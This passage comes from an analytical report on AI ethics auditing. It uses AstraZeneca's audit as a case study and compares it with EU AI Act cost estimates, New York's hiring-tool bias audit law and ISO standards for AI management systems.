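To put the costs in perspective, Mökander and Floridi cite an estimate that certifying an AI system under the proposed EU AI Act would cost €16,800–23,000, or about 10–14% of its development cost. The estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues wrote for the European Commission.

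The comparison is rough because the estimate covers a single system that cost €170,000 to develop, whereas AstraZeneca's auditors examined company-wide governance as well as selected projects. The upper estimate includes €4,800 for 150 hours of in-house paperwork and €18,200 for an outside body to review the documents, audit the data and records, and test the system. The cheaper kind of evidence in AstraZeneca's audit did not involve such testing.

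The two figures are also in different units, euros and hours. Renda and colleagues priced in-house labour at €32 an hour, which would make AstraZeneca's 2,000 hours worth €64,000 before the auditor's fee. Most experts at a workshop for the EU study thought this rate was too low for AI specialists, so the real cost was probably higher.

The EU study also estimates that setting up a new quality management system for a whole company would cost €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. This estimate is closer in scope to AstraZeneca's governance work, but it covers building a system rather than auditing one, and AstraZeneca already had procedures for quality and safety.

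Whether to count this expense was disputed in 2021. Ben Mueller, a critic of the official estimates, included it in his own. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had quality management systems, so including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

BSI, a certification company, prices the two kinds of work separately in its more recent *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). It quotes €2,390 a day for assessing a quality management system. Its standard rate for reviewing an AI system's technical documentation, and potentially its datasets and models, is €4,356 a day, with a three-day minimum. BSI did not yet have EU designation to do this work when it published the list. The law has also changed since the 2021 estimates, and in 2026 the EU delayed some of its requirements, as Philip Haynes explains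 in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

#### Whether early checks save money

Mökander and Floridi argue that audits can pay for themselves because problems are cheaper to fix when companies find them early. According to earlier software development literature they cite, fixing a bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design, but nobody measured such savings at AstraZeneca.

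The figure may not be reliable. Laurent Bossavit traces a widely repeated version of the same 15-to-1 ratio to IBM course notes from 1981 in *Rubric*, his online investigation of software engineering claims. Hillel Wayne says in his newsletter, Computer Things, that the IBM study usually cited for such claims does not exist.

Better data suggest a weaker effect. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort. The result may not apply everywhere, because all the projects used the same development method, which two of the authors' employer had created and promoted. Still, a company shouldn't assume a fifteenfold saving.

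Some ethical problems could still be much cheaper to fix early. A team that discovers before training that its dataset contains few older patients can collect more data, but after release it may also have to retrain the model and review decisions that doctors have already made. To find out whether an audit saved money, AstraZeneca would need to record which problems the auditors found, how far each project had progressed and what the repairs cost, then compare these records with those for similar problems found later.

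## What the case shows about auditing as a governance tool

Any savings from early checks would go to AstraZeneca. Patients, regulators and business partners have more reason to ask whether the audit justifies trusting the company's use of AI. The audit gave them little basis for that trust, because AstraZeneca wrote the standard, hired the auditor and commissioned the audit for its own decision-makers.

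### Independence and secrecy

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without really scrutinizing it. Nothing in the case study shows that AstraZeneca's audit was audit washing, but an outsider could not tell if it were. A company can choose principles it already meets, and an auditor that hopes for more work may soften its criticism. Outsiders will not notice either problem if the report stays private.

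A later paper by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, *Auditing large language models* (2023), gives the objection some support. It describes auditing as a systematic and independent process that includes communicating the results to "relevant stakeholders". AstraZeneca's managers were relevant stakeholders, but so were the patients in its clinical trials, who have an interest in fairness and privacy, and the audit was not for them.

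Financial auditing has faced these problems for much longer. A listed company also pays its auditor, so payment alone doesn't make an audit worthless. But the company can't write its own accounting standards, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, 2024) contrasts financial audits with business ethics audits, which check whether employees follow a company's code of conduct. Companies often keep business ethics audits private because the aim is to improve behaviour, not to inform outsiders.

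AstraZeneca's audit was closer to a business ethics audit. Mökander and Floridi argue that transparency depends on the audience and purpose. By that standard, a private report was reasonable, but it can't also serve as evidence for the public.

Mökander and Floridi also argue for voluntary audits because they can prompt internal change and cover problems that the law doesn't reach, since a use of AI may be legal and still deserve scrutiny. They warn that too much red tape could harm patients. For example, AstraZeneca trains AI systems to link patients' physical reactions to the safety risks of particular drugs, and a slow approval process could delay a useful warning.

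Internal change and public trust can require different things from an auditor. Mökander and Floridi recommend that auditors, including external ones, collaborate with managers and developers, which probably leads to better advice. But an auditor who helps design a review procedure one year may have to judge it the next, and will find it harder to conclude that the procedure failed.

A company could keep the collaboration and still tell outsiders more. Without revealing any trade secrets, it could publish a short statement, signed by the auditor, that gives the number of systems in scope, how many of them the auditor examined, who chose those systems, and how many serious problems remained unresolved.

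### How other AI audits compare

AstraZeneca's arrangements were common at the time. Between April and August 2022, Schiff and colleagues interviewed 34 people who conducted or coordinated AI ethics audits at 23 organisations in seven countries. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and the remaining five had internal auditors. The researchers invited 100 people they found through LinkedIn, organisations' websites and personal contacts, so the sample may favour auditors who were confident about their work.

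The auditors dealt mainly with technical staff, but also with executives and risk and compliance teams. They were much less likely to involve the public or vulnerable groups. At AstraZeneca, too, the auditors interviewed key decision-makers, and Mökander and Floridi don't say whether the outsiders the company consulted about its principles included patients. A patient might object to a trial's selection rule that its developers never thought to question.

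Many of the auditors had no specific measure of success, and some had not thought about one until the interview. Others mentioned more accurate models, smaller gaps between groups or simply a finished report. One said that success starts when the client acts on the recommendations. That is a better test than a finished report, but an auditor has to return later to apply it.

Nearly every audit produced a technical report, almost always for internal use. One external auditor suggested that a client could edit an internal report for its website, partly as a "sweetener for regulators". If the client controlled the editing, critics would have good reason to call the result audit washing.

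Schiff and colleagues also found that external auditors often combined auditing with consulting and hoped for further work from the same client. Several auditors had built models for clients to improve accuracy or reduce bias. Because AstraZeneca's auditor is unnamed, outsiders can't rule out a similar conflict of interest.

Most audits in the interview study concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and testing models was one of the two main activities. AstraZeneca's auditors worked from a broader set of principles, so they could ask about human dignity or accountability, which many other auditors neglected. But they tested no models, so they had less evidence of how the systems behaved.

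Most interviewees said that regulation led companies to commission audits, and many also mentioned reputation. This complicates the idea that voluntary audits fill gaps in the law, because many companies were preparing for laws they expected. If a law arrives late or turns out to be weak, they may lose interest in voluntary audits too.

### Auditing language models in three layers

Even a fully independent and public process audit can't show how an AI system behaves. Large language models, which generate text and underlie products such as ChatGPT, are also difficult to audit because one company usually trains the model and many others adapt it for their own purposes. An auditor who examines only the first company can't foresee every use, and one who looks only at a particular use may know little about how the model was made.

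Mökander and colleagues propose three kinds of audit to deal with this:

- A governance audit examines the company that develops and distributes the model.
- A model audit examines the model itself after its initial training but before its release.
- An application audit examines a product that someone has built with the model.

The results of each audit inform the others. Suppose a drug company uses a language model to sort reports of side effects by urgency. A governance audit might find that the model's developer tested it mostly in English. The model auditor would know to test other languages and might find that the model often misunderstands medical terms in Portuguese. The application auditor could check whether the drug company's tool puts urgent reports from Brazil too low in the queue. An audit of the drug company's procedures alone could easily miss the problem, because the company's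 staff may have followed every rule.

The proposal addresses the technical limits of AstraZeneca's audit well by keeping the process audit and adding evidence about the systems. It also accounts for the fact that much of this evidence may belong to a supplier, as AstraZeneca's auditors found when they asked about a partner's training data.

But the proposal doesn't explain how a customer could make a powerful developer accept an audit. Mökander and colleagues deliberately do not say who should conduct the audits or how to make sure someone acts on the results. Critics of AstraZeneca's audit would ask the same questions. A developer could choose a friendly auditor for all three layers and keep all three reports private.

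### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City made audits compulsory for one use of AI. Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

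An independent auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For example, if the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 35% divided by 50%, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer could publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

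#### Who decides what the law covers

Few employers published anything in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, some may have sent notices by email, and others may have decided that their tools were out of scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

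In both New York's and AstraZeneca's cases, the people who would face scrutiny made the first decision about scope, and the regulator or auditor had no complete list to check it against. New York's definition also leaves out more than AstraZeneca's Playbook, which included automated statistical tests that inform decisions affecting people. Under New York's definition, a score that counts exactly as much as an interview could be out of scope, even if it affects thousands of applicants.

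AstraZeneca could solve the problem more easily because its executives could order every business area to register its systems. Local Law 144 gave the city no power to search for unreported tools, and enforcement relied on complaints instead. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

The publication rule may have given employers another reason to decide they were out of scope. A poor published ratio could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost an employer far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain this. Publishing AstraZeneca's audit would have made it more useful to outsiders, but New York's experience suggests that publication can produce a flattering sample if companies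 also control the scope.

#### What the audits leave out

The law also gives auditors a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision. Most employers lease their tools from vendors, so their auditors may not be able to see the training data.

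A correctly calculated impact ratio can still hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's example calculation because it appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for an engineering job, but 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for a nursing job. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job. In the merged data, the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, which gives a perfect ratio of 1.

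#### The official review

The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department.

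The two reviews of the 32 audits show why someone needs to check auditors' work. The problems the Comptroller found were only potential violations, but the difference between the reviews is too large to ignore. No public body did a comparable second check of AstraZeneca's audit, so nobody knows whether another reviewer would have reached the same conclusions.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advised them to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. An inventory would make it easier to establish which tools are in scope, but employers would still prepare it themselves.

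### EU law and international standards in late 2026

The EU's AI Act covers many more uses than New York's law, but its main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements for stand-alone systems, such as AI for hiring or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028, according to the business federation FEDIL.

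High-risk systems will need risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which checks whether a system meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, carry out this assessment themselves. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, when the developer has not fully applied official standards. AI in a medical device needs an outside assessment if the law on medical devices already requires one.

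The postponement gives the EU's standardisation committee time to finish the technical standards. Developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Auditors will then have a standard that the audited company did not write, which AstraZeneca's auditors lacked.

The Act still leaves room for voluntary audits because, as Mökander and Floridi note, most AI systems are not high-risk. A company that wants an outside check on those systems can use an international standard instead of its own principles. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The requirements include risk assessments, internal audits and regular management reviews. ISO/IEC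 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify these management systems, including the competence of their auditors.

Certification would partly answer the objection about independence, since the company writes neither the standard nor the rules for its auditors. But the company would still pay the certifier. It would also define the scope of its own management system, so a customer should check which parts of the company a certificate covers. Like a process audit, a certificate does not prove that any particular model is fair.

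### AstraZeneca since the audit

AstraZeneca has since tried to speed up its AI reviews. In CDO Magazine's *Inside AstraZeneca’s AI Strategy* (2025), the company's chief data officer, Brian Dummann, described an "AI Accelerator" that brings together technology, legal, compliance and governance staff. He said that processes that once took weeks or months now need to take hours or days. He was interviewed by a marketing director at Informatica, a software company, so his remarks are best read as AstraZeneca's account of its aims.

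Dummann also said that AstraZeneca was combining its separate checks on privacy, security and AI governance. An employee would fill out one assessment, and the company would then decide where a project needed further review. This fits Mökander and Floridi's advice to avoid duplicating existing procedures. It could also help with the inventory that the auditors lacked in 2021, because each completed form would record a system.

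The records would be incomplete if employees could decide that a project needed no assessment. Dummann said the company was giving employees more responsibility for first decisions, while experts focused on high-risk uses. That could save time on harmless projects, but an employee who misjudges a project's risk may keep it from the experts who would have noticed the problem.
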